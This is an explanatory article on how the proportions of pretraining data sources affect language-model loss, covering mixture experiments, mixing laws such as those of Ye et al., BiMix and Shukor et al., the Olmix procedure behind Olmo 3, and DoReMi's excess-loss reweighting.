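# How the Proportions of Pretraining Data Affect a Language Model's Behaviour

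## What a data mixture is and what experiments on it can measure

A data mixture is the set of proportions in which developers combine text from different sources to pretrain a language model. Pretraining is the first phase of building the model, in which it learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. The text developers can collect does not come in useful proportions, so they have to choose them. Web pages are more plentiful than books and scientific papers, and nobody knows in advance how much of each will make the best model.

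In a mixture experiment, researchers train models on different mixtures, measure how each model performs, and fit a function that relates the proportions to performance. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI used this method to choose the pretraining data for its open model family. The institute applied it both to whole collections of data and to the web topics and programming languages within them.

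### Sources and shares

Text enters a model as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A *source* is any group of training text that the developers treat as one unit, and its *share* is the fraction of training tokens that come from it. Researchers choose how to divide text into sources. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) divided one web corpus into 24 sources by topic and, separately, into 288 by topic and format, so a source could be as broad as politics or as narrow as news articles about politics.

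A mixture of *m* sources is a list of non-negative shares *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ that add up to one. In a training run of *R* tokens, source *i* supplies *p*ᵢ × *R* of them. With three sources, every possible mixture is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent training on a single source. The equivalent shape for any number of sources is called a simplex.

For years developers set these numbers by hand. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, lists 60% filtered web crawl, 22% from a second set of web pages, 8% from each of two book collections and 3% Wikipedia (rounding brings the total to 101%). The developers sampled the text they considered better more often than its size would warrant. In 300 billion tokens of training, the model saw Wikipedia 3.4 times and less than half of the web crawl. A source's share therefore also determines its *repetition*,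 the number of times a run reuses the same text, which is high when a small source has a large share.

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) did much the same with 22 sources in *The Pile*, giving Wikipedia three passes. DeepMind did a little more testing for its Gopher model. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that its developers fixed Wikipedia at 2% and code at 3%, then compared several ways of dividing the other 95% among books, news and two collections of web text. Developers were still setting weights by hand in 2025. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, they trained a separate model on each source and found that a source's size was a poor guide to its quality. They then chose weights by rule of thumb, including six passes over scientific papers and only a quarter of a large library of biodiversity books.

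Of two even simpler rules, one gives every source an equal share and the other gives each source a share in proportion to its size. According to the survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, both remain strong baselines for newer methods, including those that learn the shares during training.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Researchers usually compare mixtures by measuring the *loss* of a model trained on each one. They take a text that the model never saw in training and compute the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. The average over all tokens is the loss, or in full the cross-entropy loss. leon2k2k2k's *Parameter Golf* illustrates the scale with base-2 logarithms, which give the loss in bits. A token that the model predicted with certainty contributes 0 bits, one with a probability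 of 0.5 contributes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes about 6.6 bits. Papers usually report the loss with natural logarithms instead.

*Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.5 gives a perplexity of about 12, which means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

Both numbers depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions, so the loss per token goes up even if the model is just as good. *Bits per byte* avoids the problem by spreading the total surprise over the bytes of the original text (in English, roughly one byte per letter). Gao, Biderman and colleagues give the conversion:

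$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{loss}}{\ln 2}$$

Their collection has 0.29335 tokens per byte under GPT-2's tokenizer, so a loss of 2.5 comes to about 1.06 bits per byte. A model that gave all 256 possible bytes the same probability would score 8 bits per byte. Tokenizers can still complicate comparisons in practice. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz relayed a concern that the losses OpenAI published for its models since GPT-3.5 might not correct for its switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o.

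Bits per byte also works for test questions. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scores models on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense reasoning, using only the bits per byte of the correct answer. This suits small models because a very small model may get nearly every hard question wrong whatever its mixture, while the probability it gives to the correct answer can still change.

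The differences between mixtures' scores look tiny. In one of their comparisons, two ways of setting up the experiment led to mixtures that scored 0.765 and 0.797, a gap they treat as considerable. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports a loss on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

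Some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, so comparing a model's loss on legal opinions with its loss on chat logs makes little sense. The sound comparison is between models trained on different mixtures and tested on the same text. OpenAI adds that nobody knows how low the loss on a given text can go, and that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about.

### Why no share can change alone

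The standard procedure, as described in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), is to draw a varied set of mixtures, train small or medium-sized models on them, and fit a function, called a mixing law, to the test losses. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that statisticians have long run experiments of this form, for instance to learn how the taste of a food depends on the proportions of its ingredients. Statisticians call the outcome as a function of the mixture the *response surface*.

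The same statisticians also met the main difficulty long ago. Shares add up to one, so raising one of them always lowers something else.

A developer whose mixture is 60% web pages, 30% books and 10% code might want to know what happens if code goes up to 20%. The extra ten points have to come from web pages, books or both. If both shrink in proportion, they end at 53.3% and 26.7%. If all ten points come from web pages, the mixture becomes 50% web pages, 30% books and 20% code. To see how much this choice matters, we can invent a formula in which the loss on some test text, such as passages from novels, equals 3.2 times the share of web pages, plus 2.6 times the share of books, plus 3.0 times the share of code.

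| What makes room for code | Web | Books | Code | Loss on novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting mixture) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3.00 |
| Web and books, in proportion | 53.3% | 26.7% | 20% | 3.00 |
| Web only | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.98 |
| Books only | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3.04 |

The formula is the same in every row, but extra code makes no difference in the second row, helps in the third and hurts in the fourth. The effect of extra code is therefore defined only relative to the data it replaces.

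Statisticians call the proportional convention the *Cox direction*. Stat-Ease's software documentation (*Trace Plot*) defines it as changing one component while keeping the ratios among the others constant. In the example, web stays twice as large as books. In *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data*, Lundborg and Pfister (2023) state more generally that any change to a set of proportions must specify what happens to all of them. They also show that the usual idea of an effect "with everything else held fixed" fails here, because fixing all the other shares also fixes the remaining one. Removing a source completely and scaling up the rest, a common experiment in machine learning, is a large step along the Cox direction.

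The alternative is to choose one source whose share changes to compensate. The online statistics text *Mixture experiments* describes the matching way to write the formula, called the slack variable approach. It leaves out one share because the others determine it. Rewriting the invented formula without web gives a loss of 3.2 − 0.6 × books − 0.2 × code. Rewriting it without books gives 2.6 + 0.6 × web + 0.4 × code. Both versions predict the same loss for every mixture, but the coefficient of code is negative in the first and positive in the second. Readers need to know which version a paper uses to interpret its coefficient for code.

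The right convention depends on the decision. The Cox direction suits a developer who wants to add something to a mixture that already works. Chen, Murray and colleagues do nearly this when their collection gains a new source. They keep the ratios among the old sources fixed and recompute only the new source's share and the old sources' total share. A developer choosing between buying books and licensing more code needs to know the effect of swapping one source for the other, and the Cox direction would give the wrong number for that.

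### Transfer effects and interactions

A *transfer effect* is a change in performance on one kind of text or task caused by training on a different kind. For example, when the Gopher developers compared mixtures, they found that a high proportion of books reduced the loss on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. The extra books replaced news and web text, so strictly the result describes the effect of that replacement.

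An *interaction* involves two training sources and one test. It is the amount by which the two sources together do better or worse than their separate effects would add up to. Suppose that a model trained only on web pages has a loss of 3.2 on the test text, and one trained only on code has a loss of 3.0. If the effects simply add, a half-and-half mixture should land in the middle, at 3.1. If it lands at 2.9 instead, the interaction is −0.2. Mao and Du write this into a formula that goes back to the statistician Henry Scheffé:

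$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij} x_i x_j$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of source *i*. The first sum is the additive part, and each βᵢⱼ measures how one pair of sources departs from it. In the example, the product of the two shares is ¼, so the coefficient is −0.8. A negative coefficient means the pair lowers the loss below what the additive part alone would give.

Transfer and interaction can each exist without the other. The table of invented losses shows transfer, since web pages and code change the loss on novels, but no interaction, because the formula used to calculate the losses is a plain sum.

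Many papers nevertheless use "interaction" for transfer effects as well. *DomainPilot* (2026), which proposes a way to choose mixtures for later training, illustrates "cross-domain interactions" with the suggestion that code may improve mathematical reasoning. This is a transfer effect, so it belongs with the first-order terms in the formula that follows, which has separate terms for pairwise interactions.

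*RegMix* (2024) plots the test loss on each source against that source's share of the training mixture. The points lie close to a line for a set of mathematics problems but scatter for web text, and the paper concludes that "domain interactions appear to be intricate". But transfer alone would produce this kind of scatter. If the loss on web text depends on how much code and how many books are in the mixture, two mixtures with the same share of web text will give different losses, even when every effect simply adds. The plot shows that other sources affect the loss on web text, but not whether any two of them interact.

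### Small runs and the ranking of mixtures

Training a full-sized model on each of dozens of mixtures would take too much compute, so researchers use *proxy runs*, small training runs whose results stand in for those of a large one. They call a set of proxy runs on different mixtures a *swarm*. Chen, Murray and colleagues used models with 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 3 billion training tokens to choose mixtures for models with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so each proxy run used about a thousandth of the compute needed to train one of the larger models. Most groups draw the swarm's mixtures at random around the natural proportions, which are each source's share of the whole corpus.

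A small model has a much higher loss than a large one on any mixture, so its loss does not carry over to the large model. Researchers hope that the ranking of mixtures does, meaning that whenever mixture A beats mixture B at the small size, A also does so at the large size. Chen, Miao and colleagues describe this as the implicit assumption behind methods that optimise a mixture on a small model and then use it to train a large one.

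*Rank correlation* measures how far the assumption holds. In Spearman's version, researchers rank the mixtures from best to worst at each size and correlate the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Suppose four mixtures have losses of 3.90, 3.95, 4.02 and 4.10 in the small runs, and 2.61, 2.58, 2.66 and 2.70 in the large ones. Only the first two change places, so Spearman's correlation is 0.8. Mao and Du also report pairwise ranking accuracy, the fraction of pairs that are in the same order at both sizes, which here is five out of six.

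Both scores look fairly high, but a developer who relied on the small runs would have picked the wrong mixture. Rank correlation measures how well the small runs order all the mixtures, while the developer needs only the best one, and the best few often have similar results. Chen, Murray and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.896 between their 30-million-parameter proxies and the 1-billion-parameter models. That is high enough to help a developer avoid poor mixtures, but it does not guarantee that the mixture ranked first at the small size will also rank first at the larger one.

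## The view that a simple formula and a few small runs are enough

A developer can't try every mixture of seven sources, but may not need to. If a model's loss changes smoothly as the shares change, a formula fitted to a few dozen runs should predict the loss for mixtures between those tested. The developer can then find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss without training more models.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a good reason in *Data Mixing Laws* to expect this to work. A share cannot fall below zero or rise above one, so a new mixture usually lies among mixtures somebody has already tried, and interpolating between known results is easier than extrapolating beyond them. They add that many formulas would predict well for the same reason, so they looked for a simple one.

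### From two sources to a general formula

Their pilot had only two sources, code from GitHub and ordinary web pages. They trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures, in which the share of code ran from 25% to 75% in equal steps. Each run used 30 billion tokens. They then measured the loss on code and on web pages separately. Once they had subtracted a suitable constant from the losses, the logarithm of what remained fell in a straight line as the source's own share rose. In other words, the loss followed an exponential curve:

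$$L_i = c_i + k_i\, e^{t_{ii} r_i}$$

Here *L*ᵢ is the loss on text from source *i*, and *r*ᵢ is that source's share of the mixture. The constant *c*ᵢ is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove. The coefficient *t*ᵢᵢ, which is negative here, sets how quickly extra data lowers the loss towards *c*ᵢ. With the invented values *c* = 2, *k* = 1 and *t* = −2, raising the share from zero to 25% lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.61, but raising it to 50% lowers the loss only to 2.37.

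Research on scaling usually uses power laws, in which the loss on a domain depends on that domain's share of the training data raised to a negative power. Ye and colleagues rejected that form because the predicted loss goes to infinity as the share approaches zero. A model trained without code still has a moderate loss on code, since it learns something useful from other text.

They then added books as a third source and trained models on 32 mixtures, with each share a multiple of one eighth. A formula for three sources had to reduce to the pilot formula when there were only two, and to treat all sources alike. Four candidates met both conditions. They fitted each to 24 randomly chosen mixtures and checked its predictions on the other eight. The table gives the average error on those eight, in units of loss.

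| Formula for the loss on one kind of text | Coefficients | Code | Books | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* + Σ *k*ⱼ exp(*t*ⱼ*r*ⱼ) | 7 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| *c* + *k* Σ exp(*t*ⱼ*r*ⱼ) | 5 | 0.333 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| *c* + *k* exp(Π *t*ⱼ*r*ⱼ) | 5 | 0.218 | 0.047 | 0.095 |
| *c* + *k* exp(Σ *t*ⱼ*r*ⱼ) | 5 | 0.037 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Guessing the midpoint of the observed losses | – | 0.876 | 0.133 | 0.105 |

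The formula with a product inside the exponential has an obvious flaw. If any share is zero, the product is zero, so all mixtures that leave out a source get the same prediction. The seven-coefficient formula was the most accurate on code and web pages, and the last of the four was the most accurate on books. Ye and colleagues chose the last one because it did about as well with fewer coefficients:

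$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij} r_j\Big)$$

Because this formula is an exponential of a weighted sum, its predicted loss on any single kind of test text is lowest when the whole mixture comes from the source with the lowest coefficient. A blend comes out best only when a developer adds up the losses on several kinds of text, each with a different best source. The seven-coefficient formula does not have this limitation, because it gives each source its own diminishing returns.

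When Ye and colleagues do not know what a test set contains, they treat it as a blend of hidden parts, each with its own exponential curve, and estimate the size of each part along with the other unknowns. In a trial with five sources, this gave lower errors than fitting a curve to each known part, as long as they allowed at least five hidden parts. They used 30 by default.

### A test on a larger model

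The most important test of the formula was whether it could find a good mixture for a model too large to experiment on. Ye and colleagues found that the ranking of mixtures shifted somewhat as models grew, so they did not simply copy the best small-scale mixture. They trained models of four sizes, from 70 million to 410 million parameters, on each of 20 mixtures. For each mixture, they extrapolated the loss curves, first to longer training and then to a model with 1 billion parameters. They then fitted the mixing law to the large model's predicted losses.

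The training text came from RedPajama, an open collection with seven sources, and the goal was the lowest loss on held-out text from the Pile. The procedure cut Common Crawl web pages from 67% of the mixture to 12.5%. It raised scientific papers from 2.5% to 25%, code from 4.5% to 14% and question-and-answer pages from 2% to 12.5%.

A 1-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture for 100 billion tokens reached the default mixture's final loss after 73% of the steps. The researchers estimated that the default mixture would need 48% more steps to match the new model's final loss, but they got this figure by extending the default model's loss curve, not by training it for longer. The choice of test also helped the optimised mixture. It was tuned to do well on the Pile, which is rich in papers, code and question-and-answer pages, so it shifted towards that kind of text, while the default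 mixture was not tuned to the test. The method can therefore fit a mixture to a chosen test, which is useful if the developer has chosen the right one.

In this experiment, the 80 small runs behind the formula used roughly five times as much compute, measured as parameters times tokens, as the 1-billion-parameter run they were meant to guide. The method saves compute only when the target run is much larger. Ye and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to between a fifth and a fiftieth of the target's training compute if the loss curves can be extended a hundredfold to a thousandfold.

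The formula can need far fewer training runs when the question is narrower. In another experiment, the same group took a 70-million-parameter model already trained on the Pile and tested how much Python code they could add in further training without making it worse on the Pile. They needed only four mixtures to find a share of code that lowered the loss on Python while keeping the loss on the Pile about the same.

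### How to read the coefficients

The coefficients of a fitted law also seem to show how sources of training text affect each other. Ye and colleagues interpret a negative *t*ᵢⱼ as a sign that training on source *j* lowers the loss on source *i*, and a positive one as a sign that it raises the loss. They fitted the law to five broad groups of text in the Pile (academic writing, prose, dialogue, internet text, and a "symbolic" group of code and mathematics) and plotted all 25 coefficients. Most of those linking two different groups were close to zero, so they concluded that most kinds of text are largely unrelated and that a model's loss on one kind depends mainly on training text of the same kind. They noted a few exceptions, such as dialogue lowering the loss on internet text and symbolic text raising the loss on prose.

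But the data cannot determine the sign of a coefficient. Because the shares always sum to one, adding the same number *a* to every *t*ᵢⱼ adds *a* to the exponent. Dividing *k*ᵢ by *e*ᵃ cancels the change, so coefficients with different signs can give the same predictions for every mixture.

Suppose there are two sources, A and B, and ignore the constant *c*. One researcher fits *t* = (−1, 0) with *k* = 1, and another fits *t* = (0, 1) with *k* = 1/*e*. For a mixture of 60% A and 40% B, they predict:

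$$1 \times e^{-0.6} = 0.549 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{e} \times e^{0.4} = 0.549$$

The two researchers' formulas would make the same predictions for every other mixture too, because *r*_B − 1 always equals −*r*_A. Yet the first researcher would report that A helps and B makes no difference, while the second would report that A makes no difference and B does harm. A third could fit *t* = (−0.5, 0.5), with *k* adjusted to match, and report that A helps and B does harm. Because all three fits make the same predictions, no further experiment on mixtures could show which report is right.

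All three would agree that A's coefficient is exactly 1 lower than B's. Replacing ten percentage points of B with A therefore multiplies the reducible part of the loss by *e*^−0.1, which lowers it by about 10%. As with the slack-variable formulas earlier, a source's effect is defined only relative to whatever it replaces, which is why Mao and Du warn against treating shares as ordinary explanatory variables.

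The plot of 25 coefficients is therefore easy to misread. Ye and colleagues divided the coefficients for each kind of test text by the largest of them in absolute value, but this does not remove the arbitrary constant. A row of (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0) looks like one useful source and four irrelevant ones. Adding 1 to every coefficient gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), which looks like one irrelevant source and four harmful ones. Both rows describe a test text for which one source is the best choice and the other four are interchangeable. That is useful to know, but it does not show that the other four are unrelated to the test text, since they might all help equally. Similarly, the result for symbolic text and prose means that symbolic text was a worse use of the space than other sources. It does not mean that a model would do worse on prose if some code were added to everything else it saw.

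The same freedom affects what the law implies about interactions between sources. Ye and colleagues answer the objection that a plain sum treats sources as independent by expanding the exponential, which gives products of shares, *r*ⱼ*r*ₖ, with coefficients proportional to *t*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢₖ. In the example, *t*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢₖ is zero for the first two researchers and negative for the third, although all three fitted the same curve. The law also has no separate coefficient for any pair of sources, so any interaction it contains comes from the shape of the exponential.

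None of this makes the predictions worse, so a developer who only wants a good mixture can ignore the coefficients. Anyone who wants to publish them could report the difference between each coefficient and that of one chosen source, because these differences do not depend on the arbitrary constant.

### Adding the amount of data and the size of the model

Ye and colleagues' law applies to one model size and one length of training, and they need separate curves to extend it to any other scale. Two later proposals include scale in the formula.

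Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BiMix*, include the number of training steps, *s*:

$$L_i = A_i\, r_i^{-\alpha_i}\,\big(C_i + B_i\, s^{-\beta_i}\big)$$

The bracket describes how the loss falls during training, and the factor in front scales the whole curve according to the source's share. If α is 0.05, for example, doubling the share lowers the loss by about 3.4%, however long the model trains. The formula has five coefficients per source, but one is redundant, because doubling *A* and halving *B* and *C* gives the same loss.

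The formula is attractive because it has few coefficients and needs few runs to fit them. For a fixed length of training, it needs only two coefficients per source, or 44 for the Pile's 22 sources, compared with 528 for the exponential law. Ge and colleagues fitted their formula to runs on four mixtures and suggest that two might be enough.

The formula is simple because it leaves out all the other sources. It predicts the loss on code from the share of code alone, whether the rest of the mixture is mathematics or poetry. It also predicts an infinite loss when a source's share is zero, which is the flaw that made Ye and colleagues avoid power laws. The smallest share in the experiments behind the formula was 0.07%, so this problem never came up.

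Ge and colleagues predicted final losses with an average error below 0.2%, which is impressive but easy to overrate. They recorded the loss every 5 billion tokens, fitted the formula to all the readings except the last, and then predicted the last one. The test therefore covered only the last twentieth of a run.

They also predicted the losses for two mixtures that were not used to fit the formula. On the Pile, the formula explained 97% of the variation on average and 79% for the worst source. Most of that variation comes from the loss falling during training, which any reasonable curve would capture, so these percentages show less about how well the formula predicts differences between mixtures.

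The practical results are better evidence. Ge and colleagues used the formula to choose mixtures for 1-billion-parameter models, which answered more questions correctly than models trained on the original proportions. On SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama, a model trained on their mixture reached the final loss of the original proportions after 80,000 steps, while one trained on a mixture from Ye and colleagues needed 160,000. But Ye's group had tuned their published mixture for text from the Pile, so the difference may be due more to the target text than to the formula.

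Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, bring in the size of the model as well. They start from the standard scaling law for a fixed mixture, in which the loss consists of a constant, a term that shrinks as the number of parameters *N* grows, and a term that shrinks as the number of training tokens *D* grows. Their *additive law* inserts a term for the mixture:

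$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i r_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Chen, Miao and colleagues explain that in the additive law, the mixture changes the lower limit that the loss approaches, but not how fast more data or a larger model brings the loss closer to it. If this is right, the best mixture is the same at every scale, and a developer can find it with small models. The alternative, the *joint law*, lets *A* and *B* depend on the mixture too, so the best mixture can change as the model grows.

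| Law | Inputs besides the mixture | Do other sources' shares matter? | Can the best mixture change with scale? | Coefficients for one test text, *m* sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | None | Yes | Needs a new fit for each scale | *m* + 2 |
| Ge and colleagues | Training steps | No | Yes, with training steps | 5 |
| Shukor and colleagues, additive | Tokens and parameters | Yes | No | 5 + 2*m* |
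| Shukor and colleagues, joint | Tokens and parameters | Yes | Yes | 5 + 4*m* |

Shukor and colleagues gave their laws a harder test than the other groups did. They fitted the laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the seven sources of SlimPajama, then predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on mixtures not used in the fit. The average error was 1.4% for the additive law and 1.3% for the joint law. The additive law was more accurate on five of the seven kinds of text, but its error on Wikipedia was 4.5%, against 2.1% for the joint law.

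Errors of this size can matter because the differences between mixtures are also small. Chen, Murray and colleagues treated a gap of about 4%, between 0.765 and 0.797 bits per byte, as considerable. A formula that is wrong by the same amount for every mixture still ranks the mixtures correctly, but an average error doesn't show whether the errors are equal.

The better evidence again comes from the four 7-billion-parameter models that Shukor and colleagues went on to train on 150 billion tokens each. Two of them used mixtures from the additive law, one chosen to minimise the average loss on the seven sources and the other to minimise the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality post-training dataset. The remaining two models used equal shares and SlimPajama's natural proportions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing scores 25%, the OpenHermes mixture scored 37%,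 the average-loss mixture 32%, equal shares 30% and the natural proportions 25%. On several other tests, including one of everyday physical reasoning, the four models scored about the same. The law helped most when its target resembled what the researchers wanted from the model.

About 10 mixtures were enough to fit the laws for four text sources, and about 20 for six or eight. As in the work of Ye and colleagues, the fit still took substantial compute relative to the final model. The runs behind the SlimPajama laws took about four times the compute of one 7-billion-parameter run, although a developer would normally train a model of that size on far more text than that run used. Both laws also assume an endless supply of fresh text from every source. Another Apple paper, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, drops this assumption by accounting for the declining value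 of repeated text.

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* offers a theory of why so few coefficients might be enough. It assumes that all sources teach the same basic skills, such as grammar, and differ in the rare, specialised ones. A model can learn only a limited number of skills, and it learns those that reduce its training loss the most. With more code in the mixture, coding skills reduce the loss more, so the model learns them in place of some skills from other sources. Every source therefore affects every other, but only through the model's limited capacity. The theory can describe this with five coefficients per source and none for particular pairs.

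The theory also holds that a model needs a certain number of examples to learn a skill well, even when it has room for that skill, and that some sources are harder to learn than others. The best training mixture therefore gives extra weight to the harder sources. Without this need for practice, the best mixture would copy the proportions of the target text, which is not what experiments find.

The paper tested the theory on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 sources. On mixtures not used in the fit, the theory had an average error of 1.5% with 85 coefficients, while the additive law had an average error of 2.2% with 595. The test does not show which of the two older formulas is better. The formula of Ge and colleagues had a much lower relative error than the exponential law (3.0% against 7.0%) but a much higher absolute error (0.144 against 0.059).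 This reversal is so large that the paper may have swapped two of the figures.

### The recipe behind Olmo 3

By 2026, developers had many methods for setting data proportions but little guidance on which to use. Published methods used between four and 512 proxy runs, and almost every group proposed its own formula and reported that it fitted well. Chen, Murray and colleagues compared these choices while developing Olmix, the procedure that the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3.

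In Olmix, developers first train a swarm of proxy models and score each one on a set of tasks. They then fit a formula that predicts the score on each task from the sources' shares of the mixture. Finally, they look for the mixture with the best predicted average score, subject to a cap on how often training may repeat any source. In most of the experiments, the sources were 24 topics within a collection of web pages, and the final check was to train a 1-billion-parameter model on the recommended mixture.

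The formula is a version of the exponential law without the factor *k*:

$$\text{score} = c + \exp\Big(\sum_j a_j r_j\Big)$$

Dropping *k* gives each fit a single set of coefficients, so two researchers with the same data will get the same numbers. The signs of the coefficients are still not meaningful, because each *a*ⱼ is the logarithm of the reducible loss predicted for a model trained on source *j* alone, and its value depends on the units of the loss. Converting the loss from base-2 to natural logarithms would lower every coefficient by 0.37 and could turn a small positive one negative.

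The best formula depended on the number of proxy runs. Chen, Murray and colleagues fitted several kinds to swarms of 25 to 118 runs and measured how well the predictions correlated with the scores of mixtures not used in the fit. With 25 runs, a formula adapted from Ge and colleagues did best. From 75 runs upwards, an exponential formula did best, reaching a correlation of 0.80 with 118 runs. Gradient-boosted trees, the flexible method behind RegMix, needed more than 118 runs to fit well. The exponential formula also produced the best 1-billion-parameter model when every method was fitted to 128 runs.

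Earlier groups may have disagreed about which formula works best because they used different numbers of small runs, and each may have been right for the number it used. A formula with few coefficients makes strong assumptions, which help when there are few runs to fit, while a more flexible formula needs many runs before it can outperform a simpler one.

The exponential formula has *m* + 1 unknowns for *m* sources, so it needs at least *m* + 1 runs. Chen, Murray and colleagues tried one to five times that number with 6, 12, 18 and 24 sources, and measured how far the recommended mixture fell short of the best one found with any number of runs. The shortfall followed nearly the same curve for each number of sources and was close to zero from 3(*m* + 1) runs onwards. A developer with 24 sources would therefore need about 75 runs.

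They present this as a correction to earlier work, which they say assumed that the number of runs must grow with the square of the number of sources. That assumption does not appear in either of the papers they name. Ye and colleagues reported that the number of runs they needed grew much more slowly than the number of coefficients, and Ge and colleagues recommended their formula because its number of coefficients grows only in proportion to the number of sources.

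The test also shows only that 3(*m* + 1) runs were enough for the exponential formula. Its benchmark was the best mixture obtained with that same formula, using up to five times the minimum number of runs. Beyond 3(*m* + 1), more runs no longer improved the mixture chosen with the formula. A different formula might still have led to a better mixture, especially if pairs of sources combine in ways that the exponential cannot represent.

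Chen, Murray and colleagues found that, for a developer who cares about the average score over 52 tasks, fitting a separate formula to each task and averaging the predictions works better than fitting one formula to the average. The resulting model scored 0.765 bits per byte, against 0.774 with a single formula (lower is better), and the correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from 0.87 to 0.98. Using three formulas, one each for mathematics, code and question answering, gave a correlation of 0.96, but the resulting model scored 0.777.

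The algebra of the exponential law suggests why fitting each task separately helps. A single exponential is always lowest when all the data comes from one source, even if it is fitted to an average across tasks. The sum of 52 exponentials, one per task, can be lowest at a mixture because different tasks benefit from different sources.

**Whether to trust the optimum.** Once the formulas are in place, a standard solver can find the mixture with the lowest predicted average exactly. It would seem odd to settle for anything else, but the exact solution did not produce the best model. Chen, Murray and colleagues got better results by adding a penalty for moving away from the natural mixture. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and multiplied it by a chosen strength:

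$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_i r_i \ln\frac{r_i}{n_i}$$

Here *n*ᵢ is the natural share of source *i*. A strength of λ = 0.05 worked best of the values tested. Suppose the natural mixture is 90% web pages and 10% code. Moving to equal shares adds a penalty of 0.05 × 0.51, or about 0.026 bits per byte, so the solver makes that move only if the formulas predict a larger gain.

The penalty helps because the formulas overrate some mixtures and underrate others, and a solver that searches for the lowest prediction tends to land on an overrated one. The proxy models add further error because their scores do not carry over perfectly to the larger model. The natural mixture is a sensible anchor because the swarm's mixtures cluster around it, so the formulas have the most data there. As expected, the penalised mixtures had worse predicted scores than the exact solution, but the penalty of 0.05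 led to a better model.

The choice of mixtures for the swarm mattered more than some of these refinements. When Chen, Murray and colleagues centred the swarm on a deliberately poor mixture instead of the natural one, the final score worsened from 0.765 to 0.797, a much larger loss than from fitting a single formula to the average. Leaving some sources out of individual runs worked better for web topics, perhaps because some topics are of little use and the formula can reflect this only if it is fitted to runs without them. For whole collections that developers had already selected with care, it was better to include every source in every run.

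In a simulation of real development, Chen, Murray and colleagues changed the available sources five times, ending with 64, and chose a new mixture after each change. Starting afresh each time took 832 proxy runs and produced a model 12.2% better than one trained on the natural mixture. Keeping the ratios among unchanged sources, as described earlier, took 216 runs and gave an 11.6% improvement. Also recomputing the proportions of a few unchanged sources took 272 runs and gave a 12.0% improvement. A model trained on the best mixture from this last method matched the natural mixture's final score in about a third of the training steps.

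The researchers had to recompute the shares of existing sources that affected the same tasks as the new ones. For instance, when they added a large collection of code, they also had to reconsider the share of web pages about software development, because both sources improved the model's scores on coding tasks.

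## The view that the weights can be learned during training

At each step of a training run, the developer can see which sources the model still predicts badly and whether training on one source helps with the others. Several groups have used these signals to adjust the weight of each source while a small model trains, which gives them a recommended mixture after one or two runs. Fitting a mixing law, by contrast, treats each run as a single data point consisting of a mixture and the losses it produced.

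### DoReMi and excess loss

Giving more weight to whatever the model predicts worst would waste tokens on text that stays hard to predict however long a model trains on it. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by comparing the model with another that has already finished training.

They first trained a small *reference model* in the ordinary way on some starting mixture. They then trained a *proxy model* of the same size on batches that drew equally on every source. At each step they computed each source's *excess loss*, which is how much worse the proxy did than the finished reference model on the same tokens. Tokens on which the proxy did better counted as zero. A high excess loss suggests that the proxy still has something to learn from the source, because the reference model learned it.

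All sources start with equal weights. After each step, the weight of source *i* changes according to its excess loss λᵢ:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta \lambda_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta \lambda_j}}$$

The step size η, which Xie and colleagues set to 1, controls how fast the weights move. They also mixed in 0.1% of equal weighting so that no source's weight could fall to zero. The proxy then trained on the batch with each source's loss multiplied by its weight, which pushed it to improve on the sources where it lagged furthest behind. After training, they discarded the proxy, averaged the weights over all the steps, and used the averages as the sources' shares of a large model's training data.

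The weights can change quickly because the rule multiplies the old ones. If one source's excess loss is 0.2 higher than another's for ten steps in a row, its weight relative to the other grows by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4.

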